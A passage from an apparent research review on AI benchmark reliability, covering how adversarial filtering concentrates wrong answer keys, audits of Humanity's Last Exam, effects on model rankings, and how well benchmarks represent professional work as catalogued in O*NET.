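Adversarial selection keeps unanswerable questions for the same reason. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models got wrong. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain, and in another the text of the option marked correct is garbled. In a third, every model chose to assess the patient and summon help, but the answer marked correct was to check the pulse. No clinician has reviewed these questions, so some may simply be hard.

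### Measurements on images

Measuring this effect requires a pool whose true answers are known. Guo used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, because people have relabelled all of them twice since the dataset's release. Guo relies mainly on the relabelling in which annotators drew a box around every noticeable object, and counts an original label as wrong if no box contains the object it names. By this measure, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong.

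Guo then ran 103 public image classifiers on the images and tried hundreds of filters. These are four points on the scale, from no filter to a very strict one:

| Images kept | Share of images kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| Those that one older classifier, ResNet-50, gets wrong | 24% | 28% |
| Those that four models all get wrong | 11% | 41% |
| Those that all 66 supervised classifiers get wrong | 4% | 61% |

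The supervised classifiers are those trained on ImageNet's own labelled photographs. The two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images, but the conclusion holds with either. The last figure is 69% with the second relabelling.

Few of the images that passed the strictest filter were ones a benchmark builder would want. Besides the 61% with wrong labels, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could have been marked wrong for naming one of the others. Only 11% had a correct label and one labelled object, and every classifier still got them wrong.

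These figures imply that about 21% of the wrongly labelled images survived all 66 classifiers, compared with under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. The 21% is far below the 95% in the earlier example because at least one of the 66 classifiers often matched the wrong label, perhaps by confusing the same two similar objects as the original annotator. A model is much less likely to match a wrong number or name by accident, so $c$ may well be higher for text questions with exact answers.

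#### Predicting the error rate

Guo fitted a curve to the filters built from the 66 supervised classifiers. In its simplest form, it is roughly

$$\theta \approx \frac{1.3\,\pi}{f^{0.47}}$$

Each time the share of surviving images halves, the label error rate among those left rises by a factor of about 1.4. The rate would double each time if every wrongly labelled image survived.

The curve predicted the results of other filters on the same images well. Its average error was 2.4 percentage points, both for filters built from 22 models that match images with text and for those built from 14 models trained on much larger image collections. Guo also applied the rules behind two published benchmarks to the ImageNet validation images. For ImageNet-D's rule, the curve predicted 41.5% wrong labels and the true figure was 41.4%. For ImageNet-Hard's rule, it predicted 47.3% and the true figure was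 53.6%.

On new images, the curve underestimated the share of wrong labels among the images that the strictest filters kept. In ImageNet-V2, a later collection made in the same way as ImageNet, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong had wrong labels, where the curve predicted 46%. In CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, only 0.8% of the labels are wrong. But the strictest filters built from the more accurate group of classifiers kept 13 to 36 images, and about half of those had wrong labels.

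Guo suggests that this happened because good classifiers almost never miss a correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image, so the filter had little to keep except mislabelled ones. Similarly, if the leading models solve almost all the correctly keyed questions in a nearly saturated text benchmark, a "hard subset" of the questions they fail could easily consist mostly of ones with wrong answer keys.

#### Where the effect was small or reversed

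Filtering doesn't always leave a benchmark full of errors. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, but a volunteer who checked a sample for Guo found wrong labels on only 10% of them, no more than in ImageNet itself. The interval runs from 5% to 16%, and the volunteer couldn't decide on 60 of the 200 images, so the true rate could be much higher.

Applying a version of ImageNet-A's rule to ImageNet's own photographs raised the label error rate from 6.5% to 24.1%. This was far below the 60.4% that the curve predicted, because the rule lets classifiers choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. That restriction prevents many classifier mistakes on correctly and wrongly labelled images alike, so it reduces the number of images selected without greatly raising the share with wrong labels. For ImageNet-A itself, people also picked out clear photographs of single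 objects after filtering, which may have removed many of the remaining label errors.

Two sets of questions about pictures gave opposite results. In one of them, VQA v2, ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the key. Guo calls a key disputed if fewer than half of the ten gave it. For example, the key for "What is this man doing?" is "dissecting worm", which only two people gave. Keys were disputed for 19% of all questions, but for 66% of the questions that six models all failed.

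AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool a model, had fewer disputed answers than VQA v2 (10.5% compared with 19.2%), although Guo had expected it to have more. This is probably because AdVQA's builders kept a question only if at least two other annotators judged it valid, but Guo thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

Wrong labels can remain even after some checking. ImageNet-Hard removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. Guo found that 32% of the images ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

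All of this evidence comes from vision, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on a text benchmark. Such an experiment would need a large pool of items with independently verified answers. Labellers agreed less on Phang and colleagues' filtered items, which is consistent with the same effect in text. The other evidence on text comes mostly from audits of finished benchmarks.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

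Humanity's Last Exam is the most heavily audited benchmark of this kind. Phan and colleagues told its human reviewers that they didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. So a question that takes a specialist an hour could pass this review without anyone except its writer having solved it.

Each question had to defeat the models before it reached reviewers, so an honest mistake in the answer key helped it get through. About 19% of the logged attempts got past the models. If 95% of the attempts with wrong keys did, an error rate of 3% among all attempts would have risen to about 15% among the questions sent to reviewers.

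#### Chemistry and biology

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It reported that published research contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers. The check combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

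One of FutureHouse's examples asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The keyed answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and doesn't appear in published tables of the Earth's noble gases. The models may have missed this answer because the question was a trick, but the answer isn't justified.

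Phan and colleagues responded with their own check of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure for the whole public set is about 15%, though people sometimes quote the 18% as the error rate of the exam.

Much of the gap between 18% and 29% probably comes from different standards for counting a question as faulty. Phan and colleagues note that if one dissenting expert were enough, their 18% would become 25%, about the bottom of FutureHouse's interval.

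#### All 2,500 questions

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the entire exam. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its published reasoning, while several models attempted it eight times. A team of in-house experts then made the final decision. For faulty questions that looked repairable, two separate groups of specialists proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose or combined them. The results were:

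- 668 questions (27%) that were sound as published
- 1,143 (46%) that the team revised
- 689 (28%) that remained uncertain

Some of the 1,143 revised questions had errors only in the published reasoning, which doesn't affect scores. The share of questions with errors that do affect scores can be estimated from the test results. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the text questions whose wording or key had changed and 7.8 points on all the text questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the text questions, and most of the other models' results imply a similar figure.

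Some revisions are debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. One question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the two models are the same. The original key was "less than 1", because real chips round numbers slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. Other corrections are more clear-cut, such as one that relocated the cause of a patient's eye paralysis to the part of the brain that controls the nerve involved.

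The uncertain group reflects the limits of the audit as well as the quality of the questions. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought experts could agree on an answer. In engineering and the humanities, most of the answers that didn't pass the first check were uncertain rather than demonstrably wrong. An evaluator who uses only the sound and revised questions therefore gets answer keys with fewer errors but covers less of engineering and the humanities.

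### What wrong keys do to scores and rankings

Let $s$ be a model's success rate on the sound questions and $m$ be how often it matches a wrong key. Then

$$\text{score} = (1-\theta)\,s + \theta\,m$$

If 15% of the answer keys are wrong and a model never matches a wrong key, its score can't exceed 85%. A score of 68% then means it solves 80% of the questions with correct keys. If every model matches wrong keys at the same rate, the wrong keys shrink the gaps between models but leave their order unchanged. The order can change when some models match wrong keys more often than others.

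Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text questions before and after their corrections. These are the percentages from the paper's table of results, which differ slightly from those in its text:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Gain | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 7.8 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
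| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 7.9 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 8.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 8.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

With the corrections, every model gained roughly 8 to 12 points, and the order on the full set stayed the same except for one broken tie. So the original exam ranked these models reasonably well but understated how much they could do.

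The results differ slightly on the changed questions, where GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. Its deficit to Gemini 3 Pro on the full set shrank from 7 points to 5. There are probably about 560 changed questions, which gives an interval of roughly ±4 points around each corrected score, so the new order at the top is uncertain. Before the corrections, the models' scores on these questions varied from 8% to 20%. Some of the original keys may have been right despite a fault in the wording. Some models may also have seen the published answers in training, and would then have reproduced the wrong ones too.

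Guo's results on ImageNet-Hard show how much $m$ can matter. Adding the corrected labels to the accepted answers raised the best classifier's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5% on the images that came from ImageNet. But when Guo accepted only objects that people had found in the image, and left out images with no ImageNet object, the classifier's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The classifier had been getting credit for matching wrong labels, which roughly offset the marks it had lost. Under this stricter scoring, models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

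Rankings aren't always so stable. *BenchMarker* (2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks for flaws, including breaches of the rules teachers follow when writing exam questions. Removing the questions with at least two such breaches changed the models' ranking more than removing random questions did. Badly written questions can still have correct keys, so this isn't direct evidence about wrong keys. It is still a reason to check the ranking after any clean-up.

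### Do repairs made with models favour models?

Zhai and colleagues used models to find faulty questions and propose corrections. If experts rely on those proposals, the new keys could shift towards the answers that models tend to give, and scores would rise whether or not those answers were right.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that their answer is right. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports a problem about effective gravity on which 27 of 48 runs, from 16 model set-ups, gave the same wrong value. A majority vote would have made that value the answer key. To guard against this, Zhai and colleagues treated agreement as a hint and let experts decide.

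A subtler bias comes from which questions get checked. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a review of every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly in three statistics exams. The review found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in one exam and none in the other two. This method takes little effort, but it finds only errors that lower models' scores. If most models share a misconception with the person who wrote the key, their wrong answers are marked correct and nobody checks the question. Correcting only the errors that lower scores therefore pushes scores up too far.

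There is little sign that repairs favour the models involved. In Guo's study, three classifiers suggested alternative labels, and two language models then judged them. The three classifiers gained 9.6 points from the corrections, while other top classifiers gained 8.7. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained less than most of its rivals.

A bias towards models in general is harder to rule out, because all the models gained. Zhai and colleagues point out that models' stated confidence also matched their accuracy better after the repairs, but that would also happen if the repairs had moved the keys towards the models' answers. A better test would be to have experts repair a random half of the faulty questions without seeing any model's answer, then compare the gains on the two halves.

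### Preventing and correcting the errors

The most direct safeguard is to have a second expert solve each question without seeing the key. A reviewer who reads a plausible answer with its reasoning can easily miss a mistake, but an expert working independently would miss it only by making the same one. SimpleQA used this check, which may partly explain its low estimated error rate of about 3%, although its adversarial filter was also mild.

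Suppose the second solver agrees with 80% of the correct keys and 10% of the wrong ones in the pool of 10,000 questions. If the builders keep only the questions where this solver agrees with the key, the share of wrong keys falls from 2% to about 0.25%. After the stricter of the two filters, about 7% of the remaining questions then have wrong keys, instead of 39%.

This check takes a lot of expert time and discards a fifth of the sound questions, probably including many of the hardest. Builders can reduce that loss by having a third expert settle disagreements. They can also save money by filtering first and having experts solve only the questions that remain, as long as they don't skip the experts' step.

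Whatever the builders do beforehand, they should measure the error rate among the survivors, because it can be much higher than the rate in the original pool. A random sample of 100 questions from the original pool would contain about two wrong keys. A sample of 100 survivors from the stricter filter would contain about 39, enough to put the error rate between roughly 30% and 50%. With only 484 survivors, the builders could check them all.

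Guo's experiments suggest that a benchmark can stay hard after such a check. At least 50 of the 66 supervised classifiers misclassified each of 5,735 ImageNet images, and 36 other models averaged 22% accuracy on these images. Both relabellings confirmed that 444 of them were correctly labelled photographs of a single object. The 36 models averaged 44% on those 444 images, compared with 79% on all the validation images. Some models moved up to eight places in the ranking between the 5,735 images and the 444, though part of that movement is noise because the smaller set has so few images.

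Models can help with such audits, but their error rates vary too much for builders to rely on models alone. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge labels and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. The pair caught 68% of the wrong labels on ImageNet images that filters had selected, but only one of the 14 that the volunteer had found on ImageNet-A. Builders who use model judges should therefore first compare the models' judgments with people's on a sample of the same kind of questions.

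Some errors will still turn up after release, so builders need a way to publish corrections. Phan and colleagues ran a bug bounty and introduced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam they can keep updating. Zhai and colleagues published a record of their changes to each question and listed the kind of specialist who might resolve the uncertain ones. Such records let outsiders dispute a revision, as someone might with the speculative decoding question.

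Corrected versions of a benchmark need clear names, just as new editions do. Gemini 3 Pro beats GPT-5.2 on both versions of Humanity's Last Exam, but its score on the original is lower than GPT-5.2's score on the corrected version, so mixing the versions would reverse their ranking. Guo recommends that developers report scores on the original and corrected answers side by side.

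## Comparing benchmark questions with the range of professional work

A benchmark can have a correct answer for every question and still cover very little of what people do at work. Researchers can estimate how much it covers by comparing its questions with a list of occupations and activities. The list usually comes from O*NET, the US government database that describes occupations by their tasks, skills and work activities.

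### How the comparison works

O*NET describes work at several levels of detail. Its occupations fall into 23 job families, such as management or legal work. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, count 1,016 occupations, 18,796 tasks and 2,087 detailed work activities, such as "Maintain medical records". O*NET also lists 41 broad work activities, such as "Getting Information", that apply across occupations.

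The comparison has four steps:

1. Researchers choose which level of the list to use.
2. A language model reads each benchmark item and names every category that it belongs to.
3. People check a sample of the model's choices.
4. The researchers calculate each category's share of the items and compare it with the category's share of jobs or wages.

### Forty-three agent benchmarks

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the range of professional work. All the benchmarks test agents, meaning models that act over many steps in an environment such as a web browser, and include at least some tasks from real work. The comparison excludes single-step tests such as MMLU. The job and wage figures cover all 1,016 occupations and come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

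Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to map tasks to the job families and to the 41 broad activities, which the paper calls skills. To save money, they mapped only 10,288 of the tasks. They took tasks from each large benchmark in batches of five and stopped when coverage was rising by less than 0.1. In practice, 22 of the 25 benchmarks they cut down contributed exactly 300 tasks each.

This rule is designed to find which categories each benchmark touches, not to keep the benchmarks in proportion. ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop account for 68% of the tasks but only 14% of the sample. This keeps these three repetitive benchmarks from dominating the results, but the published shares therefore don't describe the full set of 72,342 tasks. Wang and colleagues tested the rule by reshuffling the sampled tasks 500 times and got stable results, though this test couldn't reveal categories that appear only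 in unsampled tasks.

The paper gives two different accounts of the human check. According to the main text, two people checked 90 tasks and agreed with the model on 90.9% of job families and 89.3% of skills. According to the appendix, three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark, and agreement was 92% and 93%. The students graded the model's choices instead of making their own first, which probably raised agreement somewhat.

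#### What the benchmarks contain

Computer and mathematical work, mostly programming, dominates the benchmarks, although the paper puts it at only 7.6% of US employment. Some other job families get very little attention even though much of their work happens on computers:

| Job family | Share of benchmark examples | Share of its work that is digital |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 1.4% | 88% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 71% |
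| Legal | 0.3% | 70% |

These shares are out of 19,179 examples, which is more than the number of tasks sampled, so each task is presumably counted once for every job family it belongs to. The legal share is about 58 examples across all 43 benchmarks. If 10% of the mappings are wrong, there are about 1,900 errors, and if just 3% of those were tasks wrongly labeled as legal work, they would account for all 58 examples. The figures for small categories are therefore very rough, but scattered errors couldn't create the heavy concentration in programming.

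The employment figure is also uncertain. Wan and colleagues cite the same study for different numbers: 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to topics like mathematics and coding, and 3.5% of US jobs are in related occupations. Anthropic's figure of 4% of jobs is much closer to 3.5% than to 7.6%. With either employment figure, the share of benchmarking effort is much larger than the share of jobs, since 39.7% is about 5 times 7.6% and 11 times 3.5%.

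Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders favour work with clear instructions and results that are easy to verify. This fits the preference for exact-match grading in other benchmarks. Management tasks often have ambiguous goals, and it can take a long time to find out whether a decision was good.

Two skills, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", also dominate the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the skills' shares of employment, 3.1% and 2.4%, which they calculated by multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by how important the skill is there. This method divides every job among 41 skills. An even division would give each skill 2.4%, so the low figures don't mean that few people gather information or use computers at work. The more telling gap is that the benchmarks contain very little interaction with other people, which most jobs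 require.

### Touching a category or representing it

Wang and colleagues also report that the 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the domains and 85.4% of the skills on the list. These percentages differ from the shares above because a category counts as covered if even one task involves it.

The paper defines coverage as a percentage of all the paths through its lists, which run down to individual occupations and tasks. But its figures match counts at a much coarser level. The 56.5% is 13 of the 23 job families, and the 85.4% is 35 of the 41 skills. Nearly every other figure in the paper's coverage table also fits one of these totals:

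| Job families touched, of 23 | Benchmarks, with the number of skills touched, of 41 |
|---|---|
| 11 (47.8%) | GDPval (24), GAIA (11) |
| 10 (43.5%) | ColBench (20), AssistantBench (7) |
| 9 (39.1%) | Sotopia (19), OfficeBench (18), EnterpriseBench (18), WebArena (18), TerminalBench (12), Behavioral-1K (2 of 9) |
| 8 (34.8%) | SPA-Bench (12), FieldWorkArena (10), WebChoreArena (9), MLE-Bench (8) |
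| 7 (30.4%) | TheAgentCompany (23), OSWorld (19), AppWorld (15), WebVoyager (14), Mind2Web (13), VisualWebArena (12), WebLINX (10), CRMArena (9), GitTaskBench (7), DiscoveryBench (7) |
| 6 (26.1%) | STSS (14), MMInA (10), WorkArena (9) |
| 5 (21.7%) | LabBench (8), Remote Labor Index (7) |
| 4 (17.4%) | SWE-Bench Pro (12), SWE-Bench MM (10) |
| 3 (13.0%) | SWE-bench (7), ScienceAgentBench (6), SciCode (4), CORE-Bench (2) |
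| 2 (8.7%) | DiscoveryWorld (12), MLGym (7), WebShop (5), SWE-Lancer (5), SUPER (5), TravelPlanner (4 of 9) |
| 1 (4.3%) | SWT-Bench (8), DeepPlanning (3 of 9) |

The skill percentages for Behavioral-1K, TravelPlanner and DeepPlanning match only multiples of one ninth. The paper's list of skills has nine categories at its middle level, so these three figures probably aren't comparable with the rest. The Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects, has only 9 tasks in this comparison.

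GDPval, whose tasks come from professionals' own work, covers the most skills. It covers as many job families as GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. ColBench is close behind, although Wang and colleagues class it as software engineering. Its coverage may be broad partly because the subject of a program can count as a field of work. For example, "build a music recommendation system" could go under media or computing. The annotators and the model disagreed mainly on tasks from ColBench and GAIA, so two of the highest coverage figures are also among the least certain.

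#### Full coverage with a poor estimate

Suppose an office's work is 70% correspondence, 20% bookkeeping, 5% contracts and 5% programming. A benchmark has 97 programming items and one item for each of the other three kinds of work. Its coverage is 100% because it includes all four kinds.

A model succeeds on 60% of the correspondence, 70% of the bookkeeping, 50% of the contracts and 95% of the programming. It can therefore do about 63% of the office's work, but its expected score on the benchmark is 94%.

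An analyst could weight each kind of work by its true share. The standard error of the corrected score would be

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{d_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the share of the office's work that is of kind $k$, $p_k$ is the model's success rate on it and $n_k$ is the number of items. Here the standard error is about 36 points, because a single correspondence item decides 70% of the result. With 70, 20, 5 and 5 items instead, it would be under 5 points. Both benchmarks have 100 items and full coverage, but only one gives a usable estimate.

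A benchmark with a fixed number of questions can cover more occupations only by asking fewer questions about each. In *ORQA*, Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026) built 480 questions from the websites of regulators, licensing bodies and professional organisations. The questions cover 116 occupations in 21 major groups, or about four questions per occupation. With four questions, a model can only score 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% on an occupation. The benchmark is therefore much more reliable for average performance across occupations than for performance in any one of them.

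### Public benchmarks and academic questions

Agent benchmarks are only part of what developers report. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, mapped 452 public benchmarks of all kinds to O*NET's 41 broad activities for Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They reach 24 of the 41, very unevenly:

| Work activity | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Processing Information | 328 |
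| Making Decisions and Solving Problems | 303 |
| Working with Computers | 147 |
| Thinking Creatively | 14 |
| Establishing and Maintaining Interpersonal Relationships | 6 |
| Performing Administrative Activities | 4 |
| Developing Objectives and Strategies | 2 |
| Coaching, negotiating, staffing and 14 others | 0 |

The 452 benchmarks cover only 24 of the 41 activities, while the 43 agent benchmarks cover 35. The agent collection includes social and robotics tests, but the method probably matters too. GPT-5 could assign each agent task to any number of skills, so one unusual task was enough to add a skill. Hudson assigned whole benchmarks by hand, according to what they mainly test. Coverage figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the assignments were made.

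Even 24 may be too high. Hudson lists 107 benchmarks under "Inspecting Equipment, Structures, or Materials", but most of them ask questions about images, charts or video. The list includes Humanity's Last Exam, apparently because some of its questions contain images. MMLU counts towards at least ten activities, including "Assisting and Caring for Others". Hudson calls the mapping a candidate, not a validated ground truth.

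Hudson then uses the mapping to rate models for 38 areas of banking. For each activity, every benchmark that two models share counts as a match between them, and the model with the higher score gains points in a chess-style Elo rating. A benchmark counts for more if it separates the ten best recent models, if many recent models have scores on it and if those models are new. Saturated benchmarks therefore count for less, and so does a specialist compliance test that few developers run, even if it is the benchmark closest to a bank's work.

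Hudson tried four versions of this weighting, and the resulting model rankings had correlations above 0.90. This suggests that the choice among these weights has little effect on the rankings, but it doesn't test the mapping, which all four versions share. The rating for payments, for example, comes entirely from "Processing Information", so a model can improve it by doing better on AIME or Humanity's Last Exam. Hudson intends the ratings for choosing which models to test further, and they seem much too indirect for anything more.

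Question sets from universities can look broad or narrow, depending on how finely work is divided into activities. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) uses 615 questions from business-school cases in 18 disciplines. The questions involve 24 of the 41 broad activities in O*NET (59%), but only 108 of its 2,087 detailed activities (about 5%). The lower figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a model can prepare a particular kind of report.

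Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, started from how people use models instead of from occupations. They grouped the 100 most common work tasks in Claude conversations, which made up just over half of all use, into six capabilities: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating content and finding information. They looked through the benchmarks that developers commonly report, including MMLU, AIME, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. For two of the six capabilities, they found no benchmark that matched real use well enough to compare models. The exercise was small and relied on two people's qualitative judgements of fit, so it is better evidence that some kinds of work are missing than of how large the gaps are.

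### How far to trust a model's mapping

Checking a sample of mappings usually shows how many are correct, but it may not show how many the model missed. Wan and colleagues measured both while searching 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for work queries. They judged 91% of a sample of 50 mappings correct, but their search found enough queries for only 143 detailed activities. They estimate that an exhaustive search would have found enough for 806, at about 300 times the cost, so the count of 143 would understate what the conversations contain by a factor of more than five.

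The choice of model and prompt can also matter. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven open-weight models judge whether AI could at least halve the time needed for each O*NET task. On a scale from 0 to 1, one model's ratings averaged 0.205, while the other six averaged between 0.288 and 0.369. Giving the models more evidence and making them break each task into steps lowered the overall average from 0.465 to 0.311. Judging whether AI can speed up a task is harder than naming the field it belongs to, so mappings may vary less than these ratings. Repeating Wang and colleagues' mapping with a second model would still be worthwhile, especially for the small categories.

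O*NET itself may be out of date. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) notes that the tasks in some occupations may have changed, and that other occupations may have disappeared or emerged. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) calculated one measure of what each occupation involves using both the November 2021 and May 2026 versions of the database. The correlation between the results was 0.996, so the version made very little difference to that measure, although both versions could still lag behind the same changes at work.

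A correct mapping also doesn't show how much of the work a benchmark tests. About 27% of the tasks that Wang and colleagues mapped require only one skill, and many benchmarks use simplified versions of real tasks. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) argues that a label such as "accountant" doesn't specify which of an accountant's activities a benchmark includes. It proposes recording the activity, the materials and tools supplied, the product that the next person needs, and the part of that product that affects the score.

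What a task asks for and what its tests check can differ a lot. In one task from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, an agent has to write a script that uploads a list of users. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the list. Hua and colleagues examined all 25 public tasks of this type and found 13 in which a submission could alter the original data and still pass. A mapping of benchmark tasks to types of work would count all 25 as coverage of software work.

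### Which shares to compare with

Benchmark builders also have to decide what "the range of work" means. Weighting by jobs gives every worker equal influence, while weighting by wages gives more to well-paid work. Weighting by AI use describes what people already ask models to do. These choices can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

| Field | Share of jobs | Share of wages | Share of AI use | Model P succeeds | Model Q succeeds |
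|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5% | 10% | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| Management | 15% | 30% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Office support | 80% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 65% |

Q leads P by 64.5% to 53.5% with weights based on jobs and by 64% to 57% with weights based on wages, but P leads by 68% to 66% when the weights are based on AI use.

Weighting tasks by jobs or wages doesn't account for how long people spend on each task. An accountant may do one task every day and another once a year. Mouchel and colleagues therefore use surveys of how often workers do each task to estimate its share of their time. Hours are probably the best weights for estimating how much work a model could take over, though these hours are estimated rather than recorded.

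Weights based on AI use suit a developer who wants to serve current users, but they favour work that AI already does well. They give no weight to a task that nobody tries because models are bad at it. In the Claude data that Mouchel and colleagues used, fewer than 8% of tasks show any use after filtering. When they adjusted their ratings to fit that data, the average rating for the best-paid fifth of workers went from 3.9 times to 4.9 times the average for the worst-paid fifth.

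Use also differs between services. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), which draws on public chats, found relatively less educational use than Anthropic's index and more use related to protective services such as policing. Weights based on spending would be even more concentrated. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) estimates that 1.6% of work activities account for over 60% of the market value of AI, so a benchmark with those weights would barely measure the other activities.

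No set of weights is right for everyone. If benchmark builders publish the success rate and number of items for each category, users such as a law firm or a labour ministry can apply their own weights.

### Physical work

A benchmark for software agents can't test physical work such as roofing, so its share of construction tasks will be near zero. It therefore looks less representative when compared with all employment than when compared with digital work alone. Wang and colleagues keep physical jobs in their comparison but also estimate how much of each occupation's work is digital.

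A Claude model labeled each O*NET task as either digital or physical. Neither label fits in-person conversation well, though it is a large part of many jobs. The 88% figure for management may therefore overstate how much of a manager's work a software agent could attempt.

Such judgments can change greatly with the method. GPT-4's ratings from 2023, which researchers still use, gave court reporters an exposure to AI of 0.96 out of 1 and general pediatricians 0.48. Mouchel and colleagues' adjusted index gives court reporters 0.21 and pediatricians 0.05. The two methods differ in several ways, including the models, the instructions and the adjustment to Claude use. One of the new instructions was to rule out tasks that depend mostly on physical work or being there in person.

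Wang and colleagues included two benchmarks of physical tasks but advise caution about the results. Many robotics tests consist of simple movements such as grasping, or show the goal as an image, which makes them hard to map to occupations. The broad skills also don't distinguish physical work from digital work, so a computer task can count towards a skill that most workers use in manual work.

*Working with AI* (2025), a study of real chatbot conversations, separates the user's goal from the AI's action. When someone repairs a printer with a chatbot's help, the user's goal is to fix the printer and the AI's action is to explain how. A mapping of benchmark questions to professional work could make the same distinction.

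### Does skill at programming carry over?

One defence of programming benchmarks is that they measure general abilities. A model that can plan and debug a large program may also be good at planning an audit, and it can write software for many other fields. If so, a programming benchmark could rank models well for work it doesn't test.

There is some evidence that models that do well in one field also tend to do well in others. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) found that model rankings on individual groups of exam subjects were very similar to the overall ranking. In *BizCompass*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models with higher SWE-bench scores also tended to do better on questions about finance, economics, statistics and operations management. However, both studies compared models of widely varying strength, and almost any two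 tests will rank such models similarly.

In a broader test, Wan and colleagues had language models write work queries for 20 activities that were well represented in public chats and 20 that weren't. The rankings of ten models on the two groups had an average correlation of 0.86. But model judges graded all the answers, and a judge's bias toward a certain style could produce similar rankings on both groups. They also found that queries written for particular occupations predicted models' results on GDPval better than general benchmarks did. So general ability seems to explain a lot of the ranking, but knowing the occupation still helps predict results.

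The choice between closely matched models can depend on the exceptions. Hudson warns, for instance, that a model that leads on coding may handle customer conversations poorly.

Even a perfect ranking of models wouldn't show how much professional work each one can do. Patel and colleagues found that three models did worse in largely the same business disciplines, so success depended on the discipline as well as the model. A programming score can't show these differences between disciplines.

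Grading adds another difficulty. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 set-ups of model judges with workers' ratings of AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. In 25 set-ups, the judge ordered at least 60% of answer pairs the same way as the workers, where guessing would give about 50%. But the share of answers the judges considered acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. A company might reasonably use programming scores to decide which models to try on its contracts, but to find out how many of the drafts it could use, it would need people who do contract work to judge a sample of them.

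## Building a benchmark from professional tasks

Builders can start from professional work itself instead of mapping a finished benchmark to occupations. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers for *Remote Labor Index*. ORQA, by Krishnan and colleagues, tests models on the written rules and facts that an occupation relies on. For *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), accountants wrote bookkeeping tasks about invented companies.

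| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Main things left out | Grading | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts in 44 occupations | Physical work, talking to colleagues, proprietary software | Experts compare unlabelled model and human work | 47.6% as good or better (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects | Work with a client or a team | Evaluators decide whether a client would accept it | 41.3% accepted (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
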